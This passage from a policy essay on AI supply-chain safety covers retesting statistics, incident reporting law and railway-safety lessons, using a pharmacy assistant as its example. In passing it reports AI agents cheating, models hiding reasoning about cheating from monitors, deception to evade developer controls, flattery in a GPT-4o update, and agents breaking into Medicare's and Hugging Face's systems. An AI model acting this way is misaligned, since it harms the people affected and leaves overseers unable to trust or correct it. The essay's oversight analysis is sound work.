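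Other changes need no training, such as the one added sentence that led many more of Vaid's agents to cheat. Three of Schnurr's four layers include such changes. CERRE (2025) had warned that computing power may quickly become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning, smaller specialised models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) improve.

The computing-power threshold has advantages. A firm can estimate its computing use before it starts, and a small business that adapts a model for its own customers doesn't have to take on a developer's paperwork. A test based on risk would be harder to predict and easier to argue about. These are good reasons to use computing power to decide who must write documentation for a modified model, but not to decide whether a product needs retesting.

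The rule also does not protect integrators when the developer makes a large change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream firms, and that further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its documentation current, but the law can still treat the model as the same one even if it behaves quite differently in the pharmacy after further training.

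### How many tests a new version needs

The 3,000 tests in the drug-name condition are one case of a general rule. If the true failure rate is *p*, the number of independent tests, *n*, that leaves only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The table gives the numbers for 95 per cent confidence. Its last column assumes that a pharmacist spends two minutes on each conversation.

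| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed if one fails | Hours to mark the clean set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 |

Before testing, the firm should choose how many tests to run and how many failures to accept. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds. The firm also can't correct the assistant's answer to the one question it failed, run the same set again and claim a clean result, because the firm has now adjusted the assistant to pass those questions.

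Whether 300 tests are enough depends on how many people will use the assistant and how badly a failure could hurt them. If customers ask 20,000 questions a month about interactions, a failure rate just under 1 per cent could mean nearly 200 wrong answers, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about two.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about ibuprofen are closer to one test than to 300. A random sample can also miss a small group of customers. If 1 customer in 200 uses a foreign brand name, 300 randomly chosen conversations have a 22 per cent chance of including none of them. The firm should test such groups separately, particularly when its hazard analysis has already identified them.

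Showing that a new version is worse than the old one can take even more work. The firm would need about 23,500 separate conversations on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 failure in 1,000 to 1 in 500. It can usually test more efficiently by sending the same questions to both versions and having pharmacists read the pairs where the advice differs.

### Who should pay for the retest

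Suppose it costs £3,000 to run and automatically mark 30,000 conversations, and pharmacists spend 50 hours checking a sample at £40 an hour. Each retest then costs £5,000, not including any fixes. If the developer releases a new version every month, the software firm spends £60,000 a year checking whether its product still works.

There is a good argument for charging the developer for retesting, because it decides how often to change the model. If 1,000 integrators each spend £5,000 on retesting, one update costs them £5 million, and a developer that pays none of this has little reason to combine small updates into fewer releases. But a developer that paid for all of it might delay a correction that protects patients. It would also bear costs that depend on how complicated each customer had made its product.

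A fairer rule is that whoever can run a test once for everybody pays for it. The developer should pay to test for faults that many products share, such as confusing drug names, and publish the results for each version. It should also let integrators test the old and new versions side by side for free. The software firm should pay to retest its own instructions and tools, and include the cost of a few updates a year in its price. If the chain asks for a new feature or opens the assistant to care homes, it should pay for the tests this requires. A developer that changes a model with less notice than it promised should pay the extra cost of rushed testing.

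If nobody will pay for 30,000 tests, the firms can't justify claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the assistant alone. They might reach that rate for the advice customers receive by adding another safeguard, such as review by a pharmacist. If the assistant passed 3,000 tests without an error and the pharmacist caught nine out of ten of its remaining errors, the rate of wrong advice would be below about 1 in 10,000. The firms would have to measure how many of the assistant's errors pharmacists catch, because the errors that testing misses may also be the ones pharmacists find most convincing.

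## Reporting incidents across company boundaries

Testing and staged releases will miss some rare failures, which will first appear in ordinary use. The firm that notices a failure often depends on another firm to correct it, and that other firm may never hear about it. Reporting failures to the other firm and acting on those reports are therefore safety tasks in their own right.

### Eight warnings at signal SN109

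On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service left Paddington station in London, passed signal SN109 at red and ran into the path of a Great Western express near Ladbroke Grove. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400.

Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. His *Ladbroke Grove Rail Inquiry, Part 1* (2001) records that drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. The signal was hard to read because overhead equipment partly hid it from approaching drivers and its lights had an unusual layout, and on the morning of the crash the sun was low. Cullen thought the Thames driver, Michael Hodder, had probably believed that the signal allowed him to proceed.

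Railtrack owned signal SN109 and held records of the earlier incidents there, whichever company's train was involved. A train operator had good records only of its own drivers' mistakes. The operators still knew something was wrong. In 1998 Alison Forster, Great Western's operations and safety director, wrote to Railtrack asking what it intended to do about the signal, and got no satisfactory answer.

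The warnings hardly reached drivers learning the route. Hodder had qualified about two weeks before the crash, and his training gave him no specific warning about the history of signal SN109. The instructor who taught him to handle the train told the inquiry that teaching the route was not his job.

Railtrack set up several groups to discuss the problem of drivers passing red signals around Paddington, but Cullen found their work disjointed and ineffective. Railtrack also failed to act properly on the recommendations of earlier inquiries, including one into a serious incident at signal SN109 in February 1998. Nobody convened a signal sighting committee, the specialists who check whether drivers can see a signal clearly, to reassess SN109 after the repeated incidents.

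The firm that could have moved or redesigned the signal already had all eight records, so the lack of a shared database was not the problem. No one at the firm had to answer Forster's letter by a certain date, and no rule set out what must happen after the second or third incident. An AI developer with thousands of customer complaints in one inbox could fail in the same way.

### How railway firms now warn one another

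Britain's railway has several reporting channels, each suited to different kinds of information. The broadest is a shared incident database. Heavisides explains the reasoning behind it in *Safety data how to capture it how to learn from it*, written for RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. The railway's parts interact, so one company's data may reveal another company's risk. The companies therefore need a trusted place to put their data and a trusted party to analyse it independently.

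For about 25 years, Britain's rail companies reported incidents through the Safety Management Intelligence System. RSSB's *Cutting the ribbon on Safe Insights* announced that Safe Insights would replace it in March 2025. *Safe Insights transforms rail's approach to safety data* explains that RSSB wanted the new system to make reporting quicker and collect more detail. Speed matters because staff fill in these reports on top of their normal work. According to ORR, the database covers the main line, while metros, trams and heritage railways report through a separate tool.

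When a company finds a dangerous defect in a train, it issues a National Incident Report, an urgent notice to others that may have the same equipment, because a database that analysts study over months would be too slow. RSSB's *Management of Safety-Related Rail Vehicle Defects* sets out what train operators, infrastructure managers and the firms in charge of maintenance must do, both when they send a notice and when they receive one. If the online system is down, companies complete and email RSSB's *Urgent High-Risk Defect Report Form* (2023).

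Staff who don't trust their employer to listen can go to CIRAS, a confidential reporting service that began in Scotland in 1996 and became national after the Ladbroke Grove crash. CIRAS removes identifying details, puts the concern to the company and passes back the reply. The EU Agency for Railways runs a Safety Alerts IT Tool, which firms in different countries can use to warn one another about defective equipment.

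Accident statistics can't isolate the effect of these channels, so the case for them depends on what went wrong at SN109. The features that seem especially worth copying are the duty on the firm that receives an urgent notice and a way for staff to report without going through their manager.

### What AI laws require firms to report

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened.

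*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main legal definitions and time limits. The table adds the limits in the EU's voluntary code of practice and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | With the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
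| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay". The code of practice uses 2, 10 and 15 days, plus 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
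| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 sets the latest dates by which a provider must report. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and its first report can be incomplete. The deadlines normally run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so if a deployer takes three weeks to pass on a complaint, the authority learns of it three weeks late even though the provider has met its deadline.

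A deployer that can't reach the provider has to file the provider's incident report itself. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would treat a provider as unreachable if it had not answered within 24 hours. Firms should check the final wording before relying on that figure, but they can already put a 24-hour deadline for answering in their contracts.

The reporting rules for the pharmacy assistant depend on whether it counts as a medical device. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the Medical Devices Regulation, which already applies. It gives the manufacturer, normally our software firm, 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. If the assistant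 counts as a device, its makers can't wait until 2028 to set up a reporting procedure.

If a failure exposes customers' dispensing records, data-protection law would also normally require the pharmacy chain to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. One faulty update could therefore require reports to different offices by different deadlines.

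*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. A national authority might hold three reports about products built on one model while the AI Office holds a fourth from the model's developer, and neither would necessarily see the connection. California will publish yearly summaries with the details removed, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish their individual reports.

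### Near misses and other missing reports

None of the eight earlier incidents at SN109 would have met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions also require actual harm. SB 53 is a partial exception because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medical Devices Regulation is much broader and includes incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm.

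Lawmakers could reasonably leave near misses out of a legal duty to report. A pharmacist may correct dozens of the assistant's answers in a week, and a regulator who received all of them would have little time for the serious ones. Still, somebody needs to collect them. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries routinely do so, and that no widely adopted system exists for AI. Firms can agree to share near misses among themselves even if the law requires them to report only injuries.

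Automated monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in a cloud service, where an outage is fairly obvious. Wrong medical advice can look normal in a log, so the share of such errors that only people notice could well be higher.

The signs of a failure may be spread across companies. For example, a pharmacy chain might hear that a customer has gone to hospital, while only its software provider can see that the drug interaction database returned no match.

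Public incident databases fill some of the gaps, but most of their entries start as news stories. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Their own test shows how hard the counts are to interpret. They searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries from 2024, covering an estimated two cases, and twelve from 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

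Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people, so nearly all of that total must come from a few broad entries, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump doesn't measure how much more dangerous each chatbot conversation became, because it also depends on the number of conversations and on what people chose to report.

Companies reveal even less in their own public disclosures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases and compared them with US Securities and Exchange Commission filings by companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents for which the study had filings from both before and after the event.

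That figure does not mean that companies hid 98 per cent of incidents from regulators. Allmendinger and colleagues could not count confidential reports, and a company may have told its customers directly. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which excludes many events that matter a great deal to the person harmed. Every incident in the sample had already become public, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many never did.

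The filings show that a firm can disclose a risk without giving readers much information. They had covered the relevant type of harm for 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors and security attacks. Yet almost half of the valid matches between filings and incidents relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. After an incident, only 1 per cent of companies' next filings contained a revision specific to it. A software firm would learn little from these documents beyond the familiar fact that AI can be inaccurate.

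Public disclosure can still improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records were specific to each company, so investors could compare operators. Investors cannot compare AI companies this way if their filings describe only the general risks of AI.

### Three months to learn of the Medicare breach

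In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay mattered even though the damage was small. Without a warning, the people running the portal had no particular reason to block the route the agent had used, search their logs for other intruders or decide whether to contact patients. They could not know the damage was minor until someone told them about the incident. The delay also gave the government less reason to trust the company's account.

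AI-specific law would have done little to speed up the warning. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required AI incident reporting, with New York to follow in 2027. In California, a break-in that injured nobody would probably fall outside SB 53 unless it involved the serious kind of deception the law describes. The EU's code of practice might have covered it as a cybersecurity breach, but that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to the people running the portal.

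The portal's operators were also outside OpenAI's supply chain. Reporting routes usually follow contracts, from deployer to integrator to developer, so they can leave out people the system has harmed who have no contract with these companies. If an agent at our software firm tampered with the appointment system at a doctor's surgery, the firm should tell the surgery that day, even though the surgery is not its customer.

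A reporting deadline that starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident does not help if the firm is slow to notice it. Developers and deployers should therefore record when the incident happened, when someone first noticed it and when each company learned of it. Those dates show whether a delay came from poor monitoring or late reporting, which need different remedies.

### Why 100 deployers can miss the same fault

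Suppose a fault affects 1 session in 20,000, and 100 deployers each run 5,000 sessions a month on the same model. Together they run 500,000 sessions, so about 25 fail. Each deployer expects only 0.25 failures, or one every four months. If failures occur independently, the chance that a particular deployer sees at least two in a month is

1 − exp(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.026

In a typical month, about 78 of the 100 deployers see no failures, 19 see one and 3 see two or more. A deployer with one failure could easily dismiss it as a fluke or blame the customer's wording.

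| | One deployer | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a month | 0.25 | 25 |
| Chance of at least two failures | 2.6% | Almost 100% |
| Average wait for a second failure | 8 months | About 2½ days |
| Chance of at least two reports if people report one failure in five | 0.12% | 96% |

The last row is the strongest argument for pooling, because most failures will go unreported. Even if four-fifths of them did, the pool would probably receive several reports in the first month, while a single deployer would have about a 1 in 800 chance of receiving two.

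Pooling also gives a better estimate of how common the fault is, if the deployers report how many sessions they ran. Twenty-five failures in 500,000 sessions suggest a rate between 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 14,000. A deployer that saw one failure in its 5,000 sessions would have estimated 1 in 5,000, four times the true rate, and most of the others would have estimated zero.

These numbers hold only if someone can recognise the 25 reports as the same fault. One pharmacy might write "wrong advice about blood thinners" and another "database didn't find the drug". If the reports don't include the model version and the result of the database lookup, an analyst may file them under different headings. Failures may also cluster. A fault involving foreign brand names would affect branches near an airport far more than the average branch, and a local pharmacist might spot it before anyone analysing the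 pooled reports did.

If the software firm can replay the failed conversation and get the same wrong answer, it has found the fault from a single report. Pooling reports helps most when a failure is hard to reproduce.

The developer is well placed to pool reports about its own model because it is already connected to every integrator that uses its API. But it has a commercial reason to play down faults, and it won't see reports about a rival's model with the same weakness. Both problems favor the independent analysis Heavisides describes, though AI has no obvious equivalent of RSSB. Until one exists, integrators could at least require their developer to tell them how many similar reports it has received.

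### A reporting route for the pharmacy

The pharmacy firms need a way to report incidents that works on a Saturday evening, when the person who notices the problem is a branch pharmacist with customers waiting. The time limits below are suggestions, except those set by law, and each would go into the firms' contracts.

| What happened | Who tells whom | By when | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
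| A customer is seriously harmed, or may be, after following the advice | Branch pharmacist phones the chain's duty safety manager | At once | Conversation number, medicines involved, what happened |
| | Safety manager decides whether to switch the assistant off and phones the software firm | Within 1 hour | The same details, and whether the assistant is still running |
| | Software firm tells the developer | Within 24 hours | Model version, request numbers, the relevant text without names |
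| | Software firm reports to the medical device authority, if the assistant is a device | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | An initial report, completed later |
| A pharmacist catches dangerous advice before anyone follows it | Chain tells the software firm, which tells the developer if the model may be at fault | Same day, then 3 working days | As above, marked as a near miss |
| The developer learns of a dangerous fault in another customer's product | Developer tells every affected integrator, and the software firm tells the chain | 24 hours for each step | How to recognise the fault, and a temporary safeguard |
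| Someone outside the three firms is affected | Whichever firm notices tells that person or organisation directly | Same day | What the system did, and how to check for damage |
| Minor errors | Chain and software firm add them to a shared record | Monthly | Number of errors and number of conversations |

Every report needs a named person at the receiving firm and a date for the reply. A useful rule is that two similar near misses within three months trigger a joint review, whether or not anyone thinks they are serious. Railtrack had no effective rule like this for signal SN109. The reply should also go to the pharmacist who raised the problem, since people tend to stop reporting when nothing seems to happen.

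The chain should also tell its staff about known faults. If the assistant has twice confused two blood-pressure drugs, the pharmacists who review its answers need to know which drugs they were. Otherwise they are in much the same position as Hodder's instructors.

### Which logs to keep

Investigators can't find the cause of an incident from a report that says only "the assistant gave wrong advice." *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that help.

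| Kind of information | In the pharmacy | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The conversation, every database lookup and its result, and any reasoning text the model produced | Mostly the software firm; the developer has the requests and perhaps the full reasoning text |
| System documents and access | The instructions, model version and filters in use at the time | Software firm and developer |
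| Information about tools | The database version, its outages and what the assistant was allowed to do with it | Software firm and the database's supplier |

One of the paper's examples could easily happen when one company develops a model and another deploys it. A customer-service agent normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. If it has made too many requests, the lookup fails and it gives generic advice. The conversation would look fine, and only the record of the failed lookup would explain why the advice was wrong for that customer.

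The cause may also be somewhere the software firm can't look. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each harmless alone, had caused the problem in combination. An integrator whose product suddenly became too agreeable could have reported the date and symptoms, and left the developer to connect them with its changes.

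Reasoning text can be useful evidence, but it is not fully reliable. Training that penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to leave that reasoning out and cheat anyway, according to research that Ezell and colleagues cite. Investigators should check the reasoning against what the assistant did.

Both firms must also keep logs long enough to investigate late complaints. If the developer deletes requests after 30 days and a customer complains after six weeks, part of the evidence is gone. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and the firms could adopt that period for the assistant now. When someone reports serious harm, each firm should copy its records before changing anything. A hurried correction can protect other customers but destroy the only evidence of what happened, so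 the software firm should switch the feature off before repairing it.

### Handling duplicate reports

One failure may produce a complaint from the customer, a note from the pharmacist, an alert from the software firm and a news story. If the firms count these as four incidents, the assistant looks worse than it is. A failure can also go unreported because each firm expects another to report it.

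It is better to accept every report and link related ones afterwards. Whoever opens the case gives it a number, and all three firms use that number in everything they send, including reports to authorities. Allmendinger and colleagues did something similar when they merged records from three databases. They counted each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits.

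The record should count faults separately from events. If one fault causes a model to give 25 customers wrong advice, there are 25 events and 1 fault. The firms can use the number of events to estimate the harm and the number of faults to see how many repairs they need to make. Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures as an open problem, and databases may continue to count them differently, but the firms can avoid most of the confusion by keeping both numbers.

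### Protecting customers' privacy

A conversation about medicines can reveal that someone has HIV, is pregnant or is being treated for addiction. The chain may need the customer's name to contact her, but the developer needs only the model version, the wording that caused the failure and the answer the model gave.

Removing the name may not be enough, because a small town, a date and a rare combination of medicines could still identify someone. The software firm can often rewrite the case for the shared record as a test question with an invented patient, and confirm that the assistant still gets it wrong. The other firms can then study the fault without seeing the original conversation. If the failure happens only with the exact original text, the software firm should keep that text in a restricted file and let named investigators read it there.

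The firms also need to agree before launch on whether staff may send conversations to the other company. If a pharmacist has to ask the legal department first, an incident she notices on a Friday evening will probably go unreported until Monday.

### Reporting without fear of blame

A firm that reports a near miss creates a document that a customer, a regulator or a patient's lawyer might later use against it. Legal risk has damaged safety work before. The railway industry's joint body on wheels and rails closed when the charges over the Hatfield crash made insurance for its members too expensive.

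One remedy is to promise that nobody will punish a firm for what it reports. This would probably bring in more reports, but too broad a promise could let a careless firm escape the consequences by filing a form, and deprive an injured customer of evidence. The three firms can agree on narrower terms, under which a prompt report is not an admission of fault and can't by itself trigger a penalty or end the contract, but concealing an incident can do both. The agreement would not bind a regulator or stop a patient from suing.

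Staff who report incidents also need protection. A pharmacist might fear losing her job if she reports an error she missed, and an engineer at the software firm might worry about embarrassing its largest customer. CIRAS is a good model because it passes on concerns without revealing who reported them. The pharmacy firms are too few to run such a service convincingly, since a manager could guess which engineer had written in. They could pay an outside body, ideally one that also serves other companies, to receive confidential reports and decide how much detail to pass on.

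## Investigating accidents and overseeing the whole chain

When a problem is reported to three firms, each has some reason to look for the cause in another's work. Someone outside the three may have to investigate, and someone may have to check beforehand that each firm is doing its part. Britain first gave much of this checking on its railway to Railtrack, then moved it to other bodies between 2000 and 2003.

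### When Railtrack approved its customers' safety cases

Under the 1994 arrangement, safety approval passed down in two steps, a system railway people called a cascade. Railtrack wrote a safety case for the track and signals, including its method for judging train operators, and the Health and Safety Executive approved it. Each train operator then sent its own safety case to Railtrack's Safety and Standards Directorate for approval. The directorate also set standards that legally bound the operators.

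The idea was reasonable at the time because Railtrack knew the network and dealt with every operator, and officials expected it to stay in the public sector for some years. But ministers sold it in May 1996 and left the cascade in place, so a company owned by shareholders then made binding rules for its own customers.

That conflict could lead Railtrack to go easy on an operator whose payments it needed, or to write rules that saved wear on its track at the operators' expense. According to the OECD review, Railtrack kept the directorate apart from its main commercial activities, but the directorate's staff still worked for Railtrack. The review cites another drawback from a 2007 paper by Jack. The standards Railtrack imposed could require only the legal minimum, while standards that track and train firms agree on together may come closer to what is best for the railway.

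The cascade was also weak when the danger came from Railtrack itself, as at signal SN109. Railtrack could reject an operator's safety case, but an operator worried about a signal could only write to Railtrack.

### What Cullen recommended and what changed

Lord Cullen published Part 2 of his Ladbroke Grove report on 20 September 2001. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, he concluded that Railtrack should not have been setting safety standards or assessing safety cases, because he thought it wrong for one commercial organisation to hold such a position over others. This reasoning would hold even if the directorate had judged every operator fairly.

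The government immediately accepted all 74 of his recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Part of the reform was already under way.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The Railway Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive, takes over the approval of train operators' safety cases. At the end of the year Railtrack's directorate becomes Railway Safety, a separate subsidiary |
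| April 2003 | The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an independent body that its members fund, takes over the standards |
| October 2005 | The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) takes over independent investigations from the inspectorate |
| April 2006 | Safety regulation moves to the Office of Rail Regulation, which already regulated the industry's economics |

RAIB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not decide who is to blame or who should pay. The inspectorate had argued for keeping investigation and regulation together, because it could then use its findings directly in its rules and guidance. The argument for separating them is that an investigator may need to examine whether the regulator did its job properly.

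The reform also filled a gap left by the break-up. Under British Rail, the inspectorate had published about eight accident reports a year. After privatisation, the industry's own inquiries, which the companies generally did not publish, largely replaced these reports. In its first years, RAIB investigated about 45 accidents and near misses a year.

The last change in the table went against Cullen's advice. He wanted separate safety and economic regulators because their functions are "fundamentally different", but the government combined them to simplify regulation and gave no reasons of principle.

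In his doctoral thesis, *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000*, Smith (2002) thought it unwise to extend the system of safety cases, and explored heavy fines and prosecutions as alternatives. He argued that the safety regulators had become "captive" because they relied too heavily on Railtrack, and pointed out that many subcontractors were outside the regulated part of the industry. His warning about reliance applies to any regulator that learns about an AI model mainly from its developer.

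Evans warns that no one can tell from accident data whether any of these changes helped. By 2008 none of the safety bodies of 1994 existed in the same form, and the inspectorate had meanwhile been growing. The case for copying the British bodies therefore rests on arguments about information and conflicts of interest. These may be good arguments, but no one has measured how many accidents an RSSB or a RAIB prevents.

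### Tempi: separate bodies and late safety systems

By 2023 the state-owned company OSE managed Greece's railway track, Hellenic Train (owned by Italy's state railway) ran the trains, and an authority called RAS regulated both companies. On 28 February that year, the stationmaster at Larissa sent a passenger train onto the wrong track. It ran towards a freight train for about 12 minutes before the two collided near Tempi, killing 57 people.

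Working signals and remote supervision could have shown that two trains were approaching each other on one track, and automatic train protection could have stopped them. OSE's projects subsidiary had signed a contract in 2014 to restore and upgrade the signalling. The work should have taken about two years but was still unfinished. Express trains kept running in the meantime, and that night their safety depended on one inexperienced stationmaster.

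Greece's accident investigation agency, EODASAAM, published its report on the collision in February 2025. The investigators identified the stationmaster's error as the immediate cause, but also described poor training, thin staffing and missing safety systems. Greece had no working independent rail investigator when the trains collided, and nobody properly secured or mapped the site. The investigators found that valuable evidence had been lost, and they could not establish exactly what fuelled the fire that followed the collision.

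The Tempi crash is weak evidence against separating track from trains, because Greek railways had also suffered years of underinvestment. It is better evidence that a full set of organisations does not guarantee oversight. Everyone involved could know that the signalling was late, but passengers needed someone to check what was protecting them until it arrived, and to slow or stop the trains if that protection was inadequate.

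The pharmacy firms might face the same question on a smaller scale if the software firm promises to deliver a check on children's doses in March but the chain launches the assistant in January. Whoever oversees the launch should ask for a temporary safeguard, such as sending all questions about children to a pharmacist, and a date for switching off that part of the assistant if the check still isn't ready.

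### Should developers police their customers?

A developer that enforces a usage policy is rather like Railtrack, since it makes rules for the firms that pay it. This arrangement has considerable advantages. The developer knows the model better than any regulator does, and can compare suspicious requests from many customers. It can also act within hours, whereas a regulator might need months to gather evidence. OpenAI, for example, quickly suspended FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear.

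Much of the technology for overseeing AI models in use already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models while people are using them. For fifteen, at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use.

But these ratings are for cases where the deployer cooperates and users have at most moderate technical skill. A dishonest deployer may misreport how it uses the model, and a firm that fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in controls. Even an honest customer's requests show only part of the situation. OpenAI, for example, could not tell from a question about matches whether a child was asking. Reading more conversations would help, but Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, and few pharmacy customers would expect the developer's staff to read about their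 medicines.

The commercial conflict is harder to fix with technology. The developer loses money if it suspends a large customer, but almost none if it suspends a small one. If the developer also sells its own health assistant, it might win business by enforcing its policy strictly against our software firm. The rules are also one-sided, as with the cascade. The software firm can lose access for breaking the policy, but it has no comparable way to make the developer correct the model.

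The comparison with Railtrack is imperfect because the software firm can usually find another developer, and because a product may need other approvals besides the one under the developer's usage policy. So developers should keep their policies, which are often the fastest safeguard available. They should also apply the same rules to their own products, explain suspensions to customers, and let someone outside the sales department hear appeals. The public still needs protection that does not depend on a supplier's willingness to lose a customer.

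### Who could oversee an AI supply chain

No single body does for AI what the regulator, RSSB and RAIB do together for Britain's railway, but several organisations could do parts of the work.

| Role | On Britain's railway | Candidates for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the law | Office of Rail and Road | EU AI Office for models, national authorities for most products | Two offices may each see half of a fault |
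| Set shared standards and pool data | RSSB | Industry bodies | Developers tend to dominate them |
| Test the technology | Laboratories and independent assessors | Government AI security institutes, outside evaluators | Access often depends on the developer's consent |
| Investigate accidents | RAIB | Outside evaluators, or a new public body | No general investigator with legal powers |

**The EU AI Office and national authorities.** The AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that integrators build. Under the AI Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model if it cannot get what it needs itself. That would help an Irish authority examining the medicines assistant, provided the assistant is high-risk. If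 the same fault had harmed customers in Britain, British regulators would need their own way to get information from the developer.

These offices are well suited to regulating but less suited to investigating accidents. They can impose fines or restrict products, so a firm's lawyers will tell its staff to say as little as possible. An investigation might also need to cover what the office itself had known and done.

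**Government AI security institutes** have technical staff who test advanced models, sometimes before release and mostly by agreement with developers. They could run tests that a health regulator lacks the expertise for. But an institute that examined a model before launch should not lead the inquiry when the model fails, because its own tests may have missed the fault.

An industry body like Britain's RSSB could keep the shared fault database that AI lacks and write standard conditions of use. Evans found no close counterpart to RSSB on other countries' railways. He suggests that it may have developed because the break-up of Britain's railway produced many powerful companies but no dominant one. In AI, by contrast, a few developers supply thousands of firms. The best-known industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of large developers. A body for the whole chain would have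 to give integrators and deployers real votes, and it might be easier to start with one sector, such as pharmacy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to examine the most advanced AI developers, then publish their conclusions. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, because tests of a model alone can miss risks that come from how the company works. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible.

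Two of the paper's proposals would also suit the pharmacy. An audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance when the developer replaces the model. A separate body should also supervise the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation, because a developer could otherwise choose a lenient one. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they might gain from a larger market for audits. Their plan also concentrates on developers, so somebody else would have to oversee the software firm's instructions and the chain's staffing.

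Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, show how little the public learns when nobody has the power to investigate. They studied 962 incidents in a database modelled on aviation's accident records. Only 48 were tagged with an official response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or deployer. They contrast this with the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle, which regulatory bodies investigated because it was a transport accident. Those bodies published detailed reports, from which another researcher identified 24 sources of risk.

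A government could create a branch to investigate AI accidents or give existing investigators more AI specialists. Countries face a similar choice in transport, where some have one investigator for all modes and others have one for each. Evans notes that a combined body is usually more powerful, can share lessons between industries, and can manage an unpredictable workload more easily. I lean towards adding specialists to existing bodies, because someone investigating a death at the pharmacy needs to understand dispensing as well as language models. But an accident that starts inside a developer's laboratory may fall outside the remit of any existing investigator.

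### What outsiders could learn from the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of that kind. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

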